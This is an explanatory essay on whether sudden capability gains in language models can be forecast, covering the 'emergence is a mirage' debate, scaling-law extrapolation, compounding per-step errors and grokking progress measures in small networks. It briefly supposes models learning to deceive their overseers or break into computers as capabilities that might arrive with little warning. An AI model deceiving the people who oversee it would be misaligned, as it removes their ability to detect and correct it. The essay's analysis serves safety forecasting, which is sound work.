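# Whether continuous underlying progress makes sudden AI capability gains predictable

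## Sudden capability gains and the claim that they could have been foreseen

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn by predicting text, and they generally improve gradually as developers make them larger and train them on more data. But on some tests, scores stay near zero or chance and then rise sharply as scale or training increases. Researchers call this emergence, or a sudden capability gain. It matters for safety because some abilities that emerge this way may be dangerous, such as breaking into computers or deceiving the people who oversee a model. A developer who cannot tell when such an ability will arrive has little chance to prepare.

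Many readers of the research now think sudden capability gains pose little danger of surprise, because the underlying progress is gradual. Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, argued this in a 2024 letter, *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional*. His young children had tried to trick him at hide-and-seek so clumsily that he overheard the whole plan, which reminded him that most abilities develop slowly. To extend the point to AI, he drew on Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, a prize-winning 2023 paper from Stanford. Ng gave the example of a model that must get ten digits right, as if opening a combination lock. If its odds of getting each digit right climb gradually, its odds of opening the lock seem to leap. He concluded that AI's ability to deceive will also grow gradually, and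 that people will see it "coming from far away" and have "plenty of time" to act, provided they keep testing and monitoring their systems.

The letter goes from a claim about how a measurement behaves to a conclusion about how much warning people will get. Good evidence supports the claim about measurement, at least on some tasks, but the conclusion about warning needs a different kind of evidence, and the 2023 paper contains very little of it.

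### Loss, scaling laws and the 2022 definition

During training, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The pretraining loss measures the model's average error, and is low when the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) reported that this loss falls along precise power laws as model size, data and computing power grow, so that each tenfold increase cuts it by roughly the same proportion. Developers can use such a fitted formula, called a scaling law, to estimate a large model's loss before training it.

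*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022) reports that scaling improves general performance predictably, but that performance on a specific task can appear abruptly and without warning. Later that year, in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues gave the definition that most of the later argument is about. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and added that nobody could therefore predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their best-known example is arithmetic. OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test built around three-digit addition and subtraction until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and Google's LaMDA did the same until 68 billion.

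A less famous example in the same paper bears more directly on whether such gains can be foreseen. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell which sense of a word a sentence uses. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, did no better than guessing when its prompt contained one worked example. Its developers suspected the design of the network or its training objective, and suggested building a model of similar size with a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance on the test at 540 billion parameters without such a redesign, so the change that GPT-3's developers had suggested proved unnecessary.

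Wei and colleagues also anticipated much of the later criticism, a year before anyone called such jumps a "mirage". They noted that a score that requires an exact match can hide small improvements that build on one another. For six emergent tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests, they found that the probability models gave to the correct answer improved at sizes where the ordinary scores were still flat. But they added that this neither explained the jumps nor let them predict the scale at which a jump would come.

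### The reply of 2023

Schaeffer and colleagues took the definition to have two parts, sharpness and unpredictability, and argued that both could come from the researcher's choice of metric. To test this, they had four models from the GPT-3 family, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. They then scored the same answers in two ways.

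Accuracy gives credit only when every digit is right, while token edit distance counts the digits that must be added, deleted or changed to reach the right answer. If the correct sum is 9134 and a model writes 9184, the answer scores zero on accuracy but has an edit distance of only one. Measured by accuracy, the model family seemed to acquire the skill suddenly on answers of four or five digits, but the same answers measured by edit distance showed steady improvement with model size. The accuracy curve is steep because the chance of getting every digit right is roughly the chance of getting one digit right, raised to the power of the number of digits.

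A second experiment kept accuracy as the score but added many more questions. Small models that had appeared unable to do the task got a few answers right, more often than expected by chance. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will usually score zero on a hundred-question test, so part of the flat stretch came from using too few questions.

The researchers then went back to BIG-Bench. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier work had labelled there appeared under just two scores, exact string match and multiple-choice grade, both of which are all-or-nothing. LaMDA's jumps disappeared when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which in the two-option case is the squared gap between 1 and the probability the model gave to the right option. They could also create jumps by changing the score. Small image-compressing networks reconstructed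 pictures with steadily falling error as they grew, but a new "ability" appeared suddenly when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a cutoff.

This is strong evidence about the tasks the paper covers, but it doesn't settle the matter for all tasks. In a May 2023 blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, Wei pointed to a test of transliterating from the phonetic alphabet, where the loss on the correct answer has a large kink and several scores that give partial credit rise sharply at the same model size. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, rejects the statement that the claimed abilities "evaporate". It also objects to the strictness of the BIG-Bench count, which used an emergence score with a cutoff of 100. The score divides the total change in performance across model sizes by the typical step between neighbouring sizes,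 and a curve could miss the cutoff and still look abrupt to most people. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some reported cases looked like products of the analysis, but that nothing in their paper should count as a claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

### Three claims that often travel together

Much of the confusion since then comes from running together three statements:

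1. Some underlying quantity changed gradually while the task score jumped.
2. After the jump, someone can find a measure that makes the progress look smooth.
3. Before the jump, someone could have said when the behaviour would appear.

Gradual change is a property of the models. A retrospective fit is a smooth measure found afterwards, and it is easier to produce because anyone who already knows the shape of a rising curve can rescale an axis until the curve looks straight. The measures in the 2023 paper are more credible because neither was invented to make language models look predictable. Partial credit for a nearly correct sum is an ordinary idea, and the Brier score dates from weather forecasting in 1950. The paper therefore supports both gradual change and an uncontrived retrospective fit for arithmetic in the GPT-3 family and for the LaMDA tasks.

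The paper's frequent use of the word "predictable" makes it harder to tell whether anyone could have forecast the jump. Schaeffer and colleagues predicted, and confirmed, how existing models' results would change under different scoring and testing. Changing the score should smooth the curve, adding questions should reveal small successes, and lengthening the answers should lower accuracy in a known way. All four GPT-3 models were already available to query, and the researchers did not use the smaller ones to predict the size at which a larger one would start to add correctly and then test that prediction. Their data would not have allowed a close estimate anyway, since the two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26 and the interesting part of the accuracy curve lies between them. The paper's advice that continuous measures are "probably better for accurate scaling forecasts", and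 that anyone who prefers an all-or-nothing score may need a great deal of test data, is sensible but falls far short of demonstrating a forecast.

Public statements made the claim stronger. A 2023 news article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage*, has a section headed "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable", in which Schaeffer says of such a system, "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." Koyejo told Quanta Magazine, for its article *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, that the transition is "much more predictable than people give it credit for". Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, replied in the same article that the paper does not explain how to predict when a jump will come or which scores will show one, and that in this sense the abilities remain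 unpredictable. The science committee of the US House of Representatives went furthest, writing that the work had "debunked" the 2022 paper. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still introduces the dispute by describing the underlying measures as following a smooth and predictable power law.

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which reported the committee's remark in an explainer for policymakers, rightly distinguished explaining past jumps from predicting future ones. Researchers devised the smooth measures only after they had found the jumps, and whether anyone can predict performance at untried scales was still an open question at the time of writing.

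### From a smooth curve to a date

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist, responded to the 2023 paper that December in *Emergent abilities and grokking*, a post on Windows on Theory. He begins by agreeing with the paper. He imagines an athlete learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises steadily with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply when the height reaches about a metre. Barak and several co-authors had seen something similar in small networks, whose weights moved gradually towards a solution while the error stayed flat and then dropped.

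A coach could forecast the athlete's success quite well by measuring the jumps each week and extending the trend to see when it reaches one metre. But this works only because the coach knows to measure height and knows that the bar is at one metre. Barak doubts that AI researchers usually know which measure to track or what level a task requires. Many real tasks, especially ones that involve reasoning, need a string of smaller successes, and people often cannot identify these until someone has solved the task. Even a perfect prediction of a model's loss at a given level of compute might therefore fail to show which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of the compute cannot.

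CSET gives an example of the difficulty. The RAND Corporation had teams spend hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without, to find out whether the model helped. It apparently did not. There may be some quantity, easy to measure in today's models, that predicts the scale at which a repeat of the experiment would find that the model helps. But nobody can identify that quantity by looking at the task, in the way one can pick out the individual digits of a sum.

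In Ng's own example, deception, it is also unclear what corresponds to jump height, and the height of the bar depends on how alert the overseers are. The warning in the hide-and-seek story comes from a clumsy attempt made within earshot. If models made early, inept attempts to deceive and someone was checking for them, those attempts would also be a real warning. But that warning would come from watching for failures, and a smooth curve of per-token error would add nothing to it.

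The essayist Gwern Branwen made a blunter version of Barak's point in 2021, during an online argument about whether GPT-3 had been a surprise. Defenders of gradual progress had plotted the perplexity (another form of the loss) of successive language models on a standard body of text and found GPT-3 only a year or two ahead of the trend. Branwen objected that nobody could use that trend to predict anything they cared about. Someone could extend the line to predict the next perplexity value, but couldn't tell from it at what value a model could break into computers, or at what size it would begin to learn a task from a few examples.

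The defenders reasonably replied that researchers do study how perplexity relates to particular tasks. For at least one measure, human ratings of whether a chatbot's replies were sensible and specific, the relation was nearly linear. The defenders also asked the sceptics to name a coming discontinuity and bet on it. This was fair, because after a sudden gain it is as easy to claim that nobody could have predicted it as that anybody could have. But a nearly linear relation for one measure does not answer the question about computer break-ins.

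Wei argued that a smooth measure, which gives partial credit, would matter if it helped predict the score people want. For a sum like 15 + 23, people want 38 and have no use for a near miss. He described a test that uses the loss and accuracy of many small models to predict a large model's loss and then convert that loss into accuracy. In May 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that this worked for exact-match or multiple-choice scores. He noted that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's loss on some evaluations from models with less than a thousandth of the compute, but that other behaviours could not be predicted even from models with half the compute.

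### What a useful forecast contains

A forecast here means a statement made before the outcome is known and precise enough for someone to score later. For example, a developer might write that its next series of models has a 10% chance of succeeding in at least half of its attempts at a fixed set of network break-ins by a certain amount of training compute, and a 70% chance by twice that amount. The claim "We will see it coming" specifies no task, success rate, probability or amount of compute, so only a surprise could show it to be wrong.

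A forecast of a sudden gain has to name a particular result on a particular test beforehand. Otherwise the forecaster can pick whichever score turned out to be smooth. The forecast also needs a date or a scale. Wei and colleagues list 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters and LaMDA with 137 billion scored close to chance, while PaLM beat chance with only 62 billion. Better training data may be part of the reason. A threshold stated in parameters would have held for one family of models but not the next, so a forecast by scale must specify how the models are trained, and a forecast by date must allow for the methods to improve.

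The forecast should also state its uncertainty, as a probability or a range. A single forecast at 70% proves little whether or not it comes true, but if a forecaster makes many at 70%, others can check whether about seven in ten were right.

Lead time is how far ahead of an event the warning comes, measured in training steps, compute or months. How much is enough depends on what people need to do in that time. According to CSET, it took almost a year after GPT-4's release to design and run trials of whether the model helped with biological weapons. An accurate warning that came a few weeks before the ability appeared would be almost useless to a developer who needs a study like that before acting.

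The rate of false alarms, meaning warnings about capabilities that never arrive, gets the least attention. In the six tasks that Wei and colleagues examined, the loss was already improving at small model sizes. If it improves on nearly every task, then treating that improvement as a warning would produce warnings nearly all the time. To learn how often those warnings are false, researchers would need to include tasks where no jump followed. Dozens of BIG-Bench tasks had shown no jump as of 2022, with even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models performing no better than chance. Schaeffer and colleagues instead chose language tasks where someone had already reported a jump. That was the right choice for explaining jumps, but a false-alarm rate cannot be calculated from a sample in which every case ended in one.

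## What continuity does and does not imply for forecasting

Suppose a score, such as the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, changes continuously with training compute, and a behaviour is present only when the score reaches some threshold. The behaviour then appears abruptly, however smoothly the score changes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the simplest case, in which a score rises steadily with the logarithm of scale and a benchmark records only whether the score exceeds the threshold. The benchmark result jumps from 0 to 1 at a single point.

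Continuity is a weak property. It means that a small enough change in compute C will keep the change in the score s as small as one likes, but it doesn't limit how small the change in compute must be. A score that climbs from 1% to 99% while compute grows by a millionth can still be continuous. If one model fails and another succeeds, some level of compute between theirs must give a score halfway between, but nobody will see that score unless someone trains a model at that level.

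A limit on the slope would be much more useful. If a score can rise by at most 0.1 for each tenfold increase in compute and is now 0.3 below the threshold, reaching the threshold will take at least three more tenfold increases. But continuity doesn't imply such a limit, which is an empirical claim about how models learn.

Slow progress leaves more time to prepare, but the date of reaching a threshold is harder to predict. In Zhao's example, the error in the predicted logarithm of compute equals the error in the threshold divided by the slope. If the score rises by 0.1 per tenfold increase in compute and the forecaster misjudges the threshold by 0.05, the predicted compute is wrong by a factor of about three. With a slope half as steep, the same mistake makes it wrong by a factor of ten.

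### What else a forecaster needs

Suppose a developer wants to know how much compute it will take before a model can break into a test network unaided. Besides a continuous score, the developer needs a measure chosen in advance, a law for extrapolating that measure to larger models, a way to predict the behaviour from the measure, and a threshold for deciding that the model can do it.

Zhao describes a model of learning in which pretraining loss, the obvious measure to choose because it falls so predictably, fails to forecast individual skills. A network learns discrete skills, starting with the most common, and its loss is roughly the combined frequency of the skills it still lacks. If a few skills are common and a great many are rare, the loss falls smoothly even though the network learns each skill abruptly. Suppose the break-in depends on a skill that matters for one token in a million.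 Learning it lowers the loss by about a millionth of its starting value, too little to notice on a chart. To predict the break-in, the developer would have to choose a different measure beforehand.

Now suppose the developer does pick a good measure, the share of steps that a model gets wrong on practice networks. Three successive models get 40%, 20% and 10% wrong. If errors keep halving, the next two models will get 5% and 2.5% wrong. But if the last figure is uncertain by a percentage point or two, the data also fit a curve that levels off at 5%, with no later model getting below that. Without a law that holds beyond the data, the developer cannot tell which curve later models will follow.

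Equal gains on a measure may also correspond to unequal changes in behaviour. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, reports each model's time horizon, which is how long human experts take on tasks that the model completes half the time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results on METR's 228 software tasks and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all about equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A developer who treated them as equal steps towards a successful break-in would misjudge how far the model still had to go.

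Finally, the developer may not know how many steps a real break-in takes. If every step must succeed, a model has an even chance of completing a 20-step break-in when its error rate is about 3.4% per step, but a 200-step break-in requires a rate of about 0.35%. Even if the developer predicts exactly that the next model will get 2% of steps wrong, that model's chance of success would be 67% if the break-in takes 20 steps and 2% if it takes 200.

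### Three calculations

The size of these errors matters as much as their existence. If a task has 100 steps that must all go right, and a model gets each one right with probability p, its chance of finishing is p^100, which is 37% when p is 0.99. A forecaster who predicts p to within half a percentage point has done very well, but must still allow for a chance of success anywhere from 22% (at p = 0.985) to 61% (at p = 0.995).

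The pattern is easier to see if the error rate halves from one row to the next:

| Chance of error at each step | Chance of completing all 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 8% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 2% | 13% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 78% |

This steepness makes forecasts of a given model's performance less accurate, but it has less effect on forecasts of when some model will reach a given level. Suppose the per-step error rate halves with each doubling of compute, and a forecaster's estimate of that rate is off by a factor of two. The forecast of when models will reach a 50% success rate is then off by one doubling of compute, the same as for a one-step task.

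Multiplying the probabilities assumes that an error at one step doesn't change the chance of an error at another, which can be false in real tasks. Suppose a model attempts a 100-step task many times, and its success rate per step is 100% in half of the attempts and 98% in the other half. Its average is 99%, for which the formula gives a 37% chance of finishing, but it finishes 57% of the time. The formula can also be too high when some steps are harder than others. If 99 steps never fail and the remaining one fails nine times in ten, the average success rate per step is 99.1%, for which the formula gives 40%, but the model finishes only 10% of the time. The formula also ignores recovery from errors. A model that makes an error at 1% of steps but repairs half of its errors does as well as one with an error rate of 0.5%.

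If a model fails a test 100 times in a row, the usual 95% upper limit on its true pass rate is about 3%, because a model with that pass rate would fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty. After 10,000 failures in a row, the limit is about 0.03%. If the pass rate grew in proportion to compute, a model at the 3% limit would need about 17 times as much compute to reach 50%, and a model at the 0.03% limit would need about 1,700 times as much, so the longer test would give a hundred times as much warning, measured in compute.

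The amount of warning depends heavily on the assumption, as the 100-step task shows. Pass rates of 50%, 3% and 0.03% on that task correspond to error rates per step of 0.7%, 3.4% and 7.8%. If the error rate falls in inverse proportion to compute, the two warnings shrink to about fivefold and elevenfold increases in compute, so making a hundred times as many attempts only roughly doubles the warning. Repeated sampling is still the basis of some practical forecasting methods, but how much warning it gives depends on the growth law, which cannot be inferred from a string of failures. The limits on the pass rate also apply only to the prompts and tools in the test, and better elicitation can raise the pass rate without extra training compute.

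The third calculation is about dates. Suppose some quantity doubles every four months, and nobody knows the threshold to better than a factor of four. A factor of four is two doublings, so the highest plausible threshold would be crossed eight months after the lowest. This gap doesn't depend on how far away the threshold is, but the effect of uncertainty about the growth rate increases with distance. For a threshold 64 times the present level, or six doublings away, the crossing is 18 months off if the doubling time is three months and 30 months off if it is five. Even the eight-month gap is serious when preparation takes as long as the biological-weapons trials of GPT-4 did.

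### Why early data fix the later curve poorly

All three calculations take the growth law as given. Many quantities follow a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The standard formula is s(t) = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where L is the ceiling, m the midpoint and k the initial growth rate. Well before the midpoint, this is almost exactly an exponential, L·e^(−km)·e^(kt). Early data can therefore determine k and the product L·e^(−km), but not L and m separately. Doubling the ceiling and moving the midpoint one doubling time later gives nearly the same early curve. With a doubling time of four months, two sigmoids whose ceilings differ by a factor of 16 can fit the same early data even though their midpoints are 16 months apart.

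The sigmoid falls below the exponential by a fraction equal to its progress towards the ceiling. At 5% of the ceiling it is 5% lower, a difference that measurement noise can easily hide.

Epidemiologists faced this problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, fitted an epidemic model with a lockdown term to Spain's case counts up to 29 March 2020. The model matched the past well but gave only a 26% chance that the lockdown would make cases peak. Cases did peak about three weeks later, possibly helped by tighter restrictions from 30 March. The forecasts spread just as widely when the researchers fitted the model to error-free counts from a simulation, so better data would not have solved the problem. *Simple framework for real-time forecast in a data-limited situation*, a study of the Zika outbreaks in Brazil in 2015 and 2016, reports that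 estimates of an outbreak's final size stabilized only once the data extended slightly past the turning point.

The same ambiguity has appeared in AI. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid to the time horizons of 15 leading models and got a midpoint of 6 June 2025. An earlier sigmoid fitted by METR had put the midpoint far in the future. Ge, Bastani and Bastani wrote that data alone cannot rule out either a plateau or continued exponential growth, and they did not offer their curve as a forecast. A sigmoid can at most double after its midpoint. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR's plot still showed exponential growth when its last model was added in May 2026, so the plateau did not come when the 2025 midpoint implied it would.

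Ge and colleagues also proved that if overall ability is the product of several technologies, each following its own sigmoid and each starting later than the one before, it keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last of them levels off. This makes exponential trends harder to trust, because whether the trend continues depends on whether someone invents another technology in time, and the past curve contains no information about that.

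### Breaks beyond the data

Scaling laws for neural networks face a similar difficulty. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a family of curves for how a measure y, such as an error rate, changes with a quantity x, such as the amount of training data:

y = a + b·x^(−c₀) · ∏ᵢ (1 + (x/dᵢ)^(1/fᵢ))^(−cᵢfᵢ)

Without the product, this is an ordinary power law that levels off at a. When a is zero, it is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes. Each factor in the product bends the line once. The constant dᵢ sets where the bend, or break, occurs, cᵢ sets how much the slope changes there, and fᵢ sets how gradual the change is.

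With enough breaks the formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit to past data proves little. The researchers therefore fitted it to smaller-scale results and checked its predictions at larger scales. On a standard collection of tasks, it gave the best predictions of any formula for 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks, compared with 14% and 10% for the next best. In one test it predicted results at more than 100,000 times the largest scale in the fitted data. This is good evidence that some downstream performance follows laws that hold at larger scales. But the fitted points usually covered the region around a break, so most of these successes are predictions of performance after a break that is already visible.

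Caballero and colleagues trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind current language models) to do four-digit addition, using between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging more than 1,000 runs for each amount of data. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. The researchers could predict the rest of the curve accurately only once their data extended to at least 720 examples, well beyond this break. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had averaged infinitely many runs, they still needed data up to about 415 examples. They concluded that no current method can extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far enough beyond the data.

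The formula gives a smooth curve whether a break is gradual or sharp, but a sharp break lowers the curve much less beforehand. If a forecaster's data stop at half the scale where a break with c = 2 occurs, a gradual break (f = 0.5) will already have lowered the curve by 20%, which careful measurement could detect. A sharp break (f = 0.1) will have lowered it by about 0.02%.

Forecasters can at least report this uncertainty. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) notes that most existing methods produce a single best estimate, and develops one that gives a range. But when the data show no sign of a coming break, the width of any such range must come from assumptions about how common breaks are.

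### When a forecaster knows the component skills

Forecasters can still predict some sharp curves. If a task needs several skills, a forecaster who knows what they are and how each improves can calculate the combined curve before it rises. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa, Lubana and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple formula. Suppose a task needs n skills, and at each training step the model has probability p of learning each skill it still lacks. After t steps it has learned a given skill with probability 1 − (1 − p)^t, and all n of them with probability (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n.

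With p at 1%, the chance of having a given skill reaches 50% after about 69 steps. For a task that needs 10 skills it takes about 269 steps, and for one that needs 100 skills about 495. The transition is proportionally much more sudden for the 100-skill task, where reaching a 90% chance takes about 1.8 times as many steps as reaching a 10% chance, compared with 22 times for a single skill. At step 69, the chance of being able to do the 100-skill task is less than one in a billion billion billion. Yet anyone who has measured p by then can calculate that the chance will reach 50% around step 495, and an error of 10% in p would shift that estimate by only about 10%.

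The formula assumes that the model learns each skill independently, at the same rate, and never forgets one. Okawa and colleagues found a similar pattern in small image generators trained on coloured shapes. The generators suddenly learned to draw a small blue triangle around the 40th pass through the training data, although every training picture differed from that combination in at least two properties. They mastered colour last, and it had held back the rest. The researchers matched the formula to the general shape of the learning curve afterwards, and did not use it to forecast the jump. Their other experiments show how such a forecast could fail. One generator learned to change shapes only once its training set contained more than a certain number of examples, so a component skill can have a threshold of its own. Another was trained on every individual property but still drew small triangles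 when instructed to draw small circles.

Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, reach a related result without listing the skills. They assume that each piece of text requires a few randomly chosen skills, and that a model's comprehension errors track its excess loss, the part of the loss above the unavoidable uncertainty of language. Under a typical scaling law, making both the model and its training data ten times larger roughly halves this excess. Their theorem guarantees that the larger model will perform at least as well on pairs of skills as the smaller model was guaranteed to perform on single skills. Another tenfold increase in both extends the guarantee to groups of four.

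These guarantees are lower bounds on ability. They can give a scale by which a model should have acquired a combination of skills, but they do not rule out that it will do so much earlier. For a dangerous capability, the earliest plausible date matters most. The theory also cannot predict how fast the loss will fall within a particular field, such as mathematics or coding.

Evidence from real language models supports predicting the order in which capabilities appear more strongly than predicting when they appear. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked 91 simple and composite tasks through the training of models with between 410 million and 13 billion parameters. A composite task might be to turn "run" into "running" and then capitalize it. Different models acquired the tasks in much the same order, and in 54 of 76 cases the composite came no earlier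 than its components. The researchers could also reconstruct a composite task's learning curve from the curves of tasks that the model handled similarly internally, with an average R² between 0.68 and 0.84 depending on the model (1 would be a perfect match). But when they used only the simple tasks, the typical error grew for every model, by an average of 13.5 percentage points of accuracy.

Liu and colleagues also did not predict the composite score ahead of time. They estimated it at a given point in training from the other tasks' scores at that same point. They identified similar tasks using prompts that the model had answered correctly, so the model already had to be able to do the composite task. They also excluded tasks whose scores barely changed during training, most of which involved reversing a word and stayed near zero throughout. Including these tasks could have shown how often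 the method predicts an ability that never appears.

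## Hidden progress inside small networks, and tests of it as an advance warning

Accuracy and loss measure a network's outputs, and both can stay flat for most of a training run while the weights keep changing. Researchers have therefore looked in the weights for signs that a sudden gain is coming. They have mostly used very small networks and artificial tasks, because they can then check every possible answer, study the finished network's inner workings and repeat the training hundreds of times. These experiments give some of the clearest evidence that gradual progress can underlie a jump. But researchers usually found the progress afterwards, using knowledge that nobody would have had during the run, and attempts to forecast jumps from such signals have had mixed success.

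### Sparse parity and the Fourier gap

The small networks that Barak mentioned alongside his hurdle analogy were learning a puzzle called sparse parity. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on strings of n bits, each written as +1 or −1. The correct label for a string is the product of k of its bits, always in the same positions, which the network has to discover. If 3 of 50 bits matter, there are 19,600 possible sets of positions. The puzzle is hard because someone who has found only two of the three bits still predicts the label no better than chance, so they can't tell from their score that they are close.

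Many kinds of network solved it nonetheless, usually after a long stretch with no visible improvement and then a rapid fall in errors. Two results suggest that the networks were not searching blindly, although the pattern of errors looked that way. A blind search sometimes gets lucky early, but none of a million repeated runs finished near the start. The time a run took also depended mainly on its starting weights, and much less on which examples it saw.

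The explanation lies in the gradient, which determines how each training step pushes each weight. Take a single neuron that adds up all the bits, with every weight starting at 1, and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. With a simple loss, the average push on the weight of bit i is the average, over all inputs, of

y · xᵢ · 1[x₁ + … + xₙ ≥ 0]

Here y is the label, and the last factor is 1 when the sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise. If bit i is one of the k that matter, multiplying y by xᵢ cancels that bit and leaves a product of k − 1 bits. If bit i is irrelevant, the result is a product of k + 1 bits. Mathematicians call the correlation between such a product and a function of the bits a Fourier coefficient. For the last factor, these coefficients are larger for products of fewer bits, at least when k is even, so the relevant weights get larger gradients. Barak and colleagues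 call the difference between the coefficients a Fourier gap.

With 51 bits of which 2 matter, the average push on a relevant weight is 49 times as strong as on an irrelevant one. But that average is only about 0.06 per example, while any single example pushes by −1, 0 or 1, so the relevant weights begin to stand out from the noise only after roughly a thousand examples. The gap shrinks as more bits matter, and the number of examples needed grows roughly as n^(k−1), where n is the number of bits and k is the number that matter. One neuron of this kind cannot compute the parity, but in a full network the same slight advantage builds up over many steps while the error stays near 50%. For a simplified network that they could analyse exactly, Barak and colleagues proved that when at least three bits matter and the input is long, the error stays at 49% or more for nearly all the time before the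 network succeeds.

To compute the Fourier gap, a researcher must already know which bits matter, because the gap compares the push on those bits with the push on the rest. Someone who knows this has already solved the puzzle and does not need the network. Barak and colleagues also measured the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value, which does not require knowing the answer. Random pushes move a weight a distance that grows with the square root of the number of steps, while a consistent push moves it in proportion to the number of steps. In their plots, the largest distance grew while the loss was flat, in a way that random movement could not explain.

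They did not use it to predict when a run would succeed. Their definition of a progress measure requires only that the quantity carry some information about the time remaining. They point out that even trivial quantities qualify, such as the number of candidate answers a program has checked so far in a fixed order. They wanted to rule out blind search, which requires much less than forecasting does.

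### Modular addition and the finished algorithm

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) is a study of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly learns to solve those too. The researchers trained a small transformer to add modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and soon got all of those right. Its accuracy on the rest stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) and then rose to nearly 100%.

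The researchers took the trained network apart to work out how it adds. It places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and turns addition into rotation. To score a candidate answer c for the sum a + b, it adds up terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), using five values of k, called frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. All five terms reach their maximum together only when c is correct. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%.

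They then reanalyzed the training run using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the error the network would make if its outputs contained only the waves at the five frequencies, so it falls as the rotation method takes shape. Excluded loss is the error on the training examples with only those waves removed. It stays low while the network relies on memory and rises as the rotation method takes over.

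The two measures divide the run into three phases. Up to epoch 1,400 the network memorised, and the five frequencies played no part. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400 the rotation method was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The sudden drop in test loss came only in the third phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000, when the network shed its memorised answers. Weight decay, a standard training setting that steadily shrinks the weights, caused this shedding by favouring the solution that works with smaller weights.

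In hindsight, the first signs appeared about 8,000 epochs before the jump. But nobody could have computed either measure at the time, because both require the five frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. They could not have taken the frequencies from an earlier run either. In one set of three runs that differed only in their random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights, the networks used six, five and seven frequencies, and no frequency appeared in all three. There are 56 distinct frequencies, and so about 3.8 million possible sets of five.

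A researcher who knew only that the solution would use a small set of frequencies could track how concentrated the weights are on a few of them. Nanda and colleagues measured this concentration, and it rose sharply in the last phase, together with the jump. Most of the apparent lead time therefore depended on knowing which frequencies the network would end up using. Measuring the overall size of the weights requires no knowledge of the task. That size fell smoothly from epoch 1,400 onwards, but nobody knew at what size the test score would jump. Nanda and colleagues say they lack a general theory that would predict the timing of the jump.

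*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) applies restricted and excluded loss to a wider family of tasks, in which networks learn the combination rules of mathematical groups. Restricted loss again started to fall before the networks grokked. The approach therefore works on more than one problem, but researchers still have to work out the network's algorithm before they can use these measures.

### Measures that need less knowledge of the task

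In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) try to do without such an account. They divide a network into an encoder, which turns each input into a list of numbers called its representation, and a readout, the final layer that turns those numbers into an answer. Their main measure, the critical dimension, uses the correct labels but nothing else about the task. To calculate it, they project the representations at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and find the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries can still separate the classes at least half the time. A low critical dimension means the encoder keeps the classes well apart.

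Chou and colleagues tracked this measure on modular addition, sparse parity and a task about combining permutations. In every case it began to fall before the network started to grok. Depending on the task and the type of network, roughly 20% to 80% of the total fall on training examples came before grokking began, as did 5% to 50% of the fall on unseen examples. Meanwhile, the readout had fit the training examples before the representations were good enough to support correct answers on new ones.

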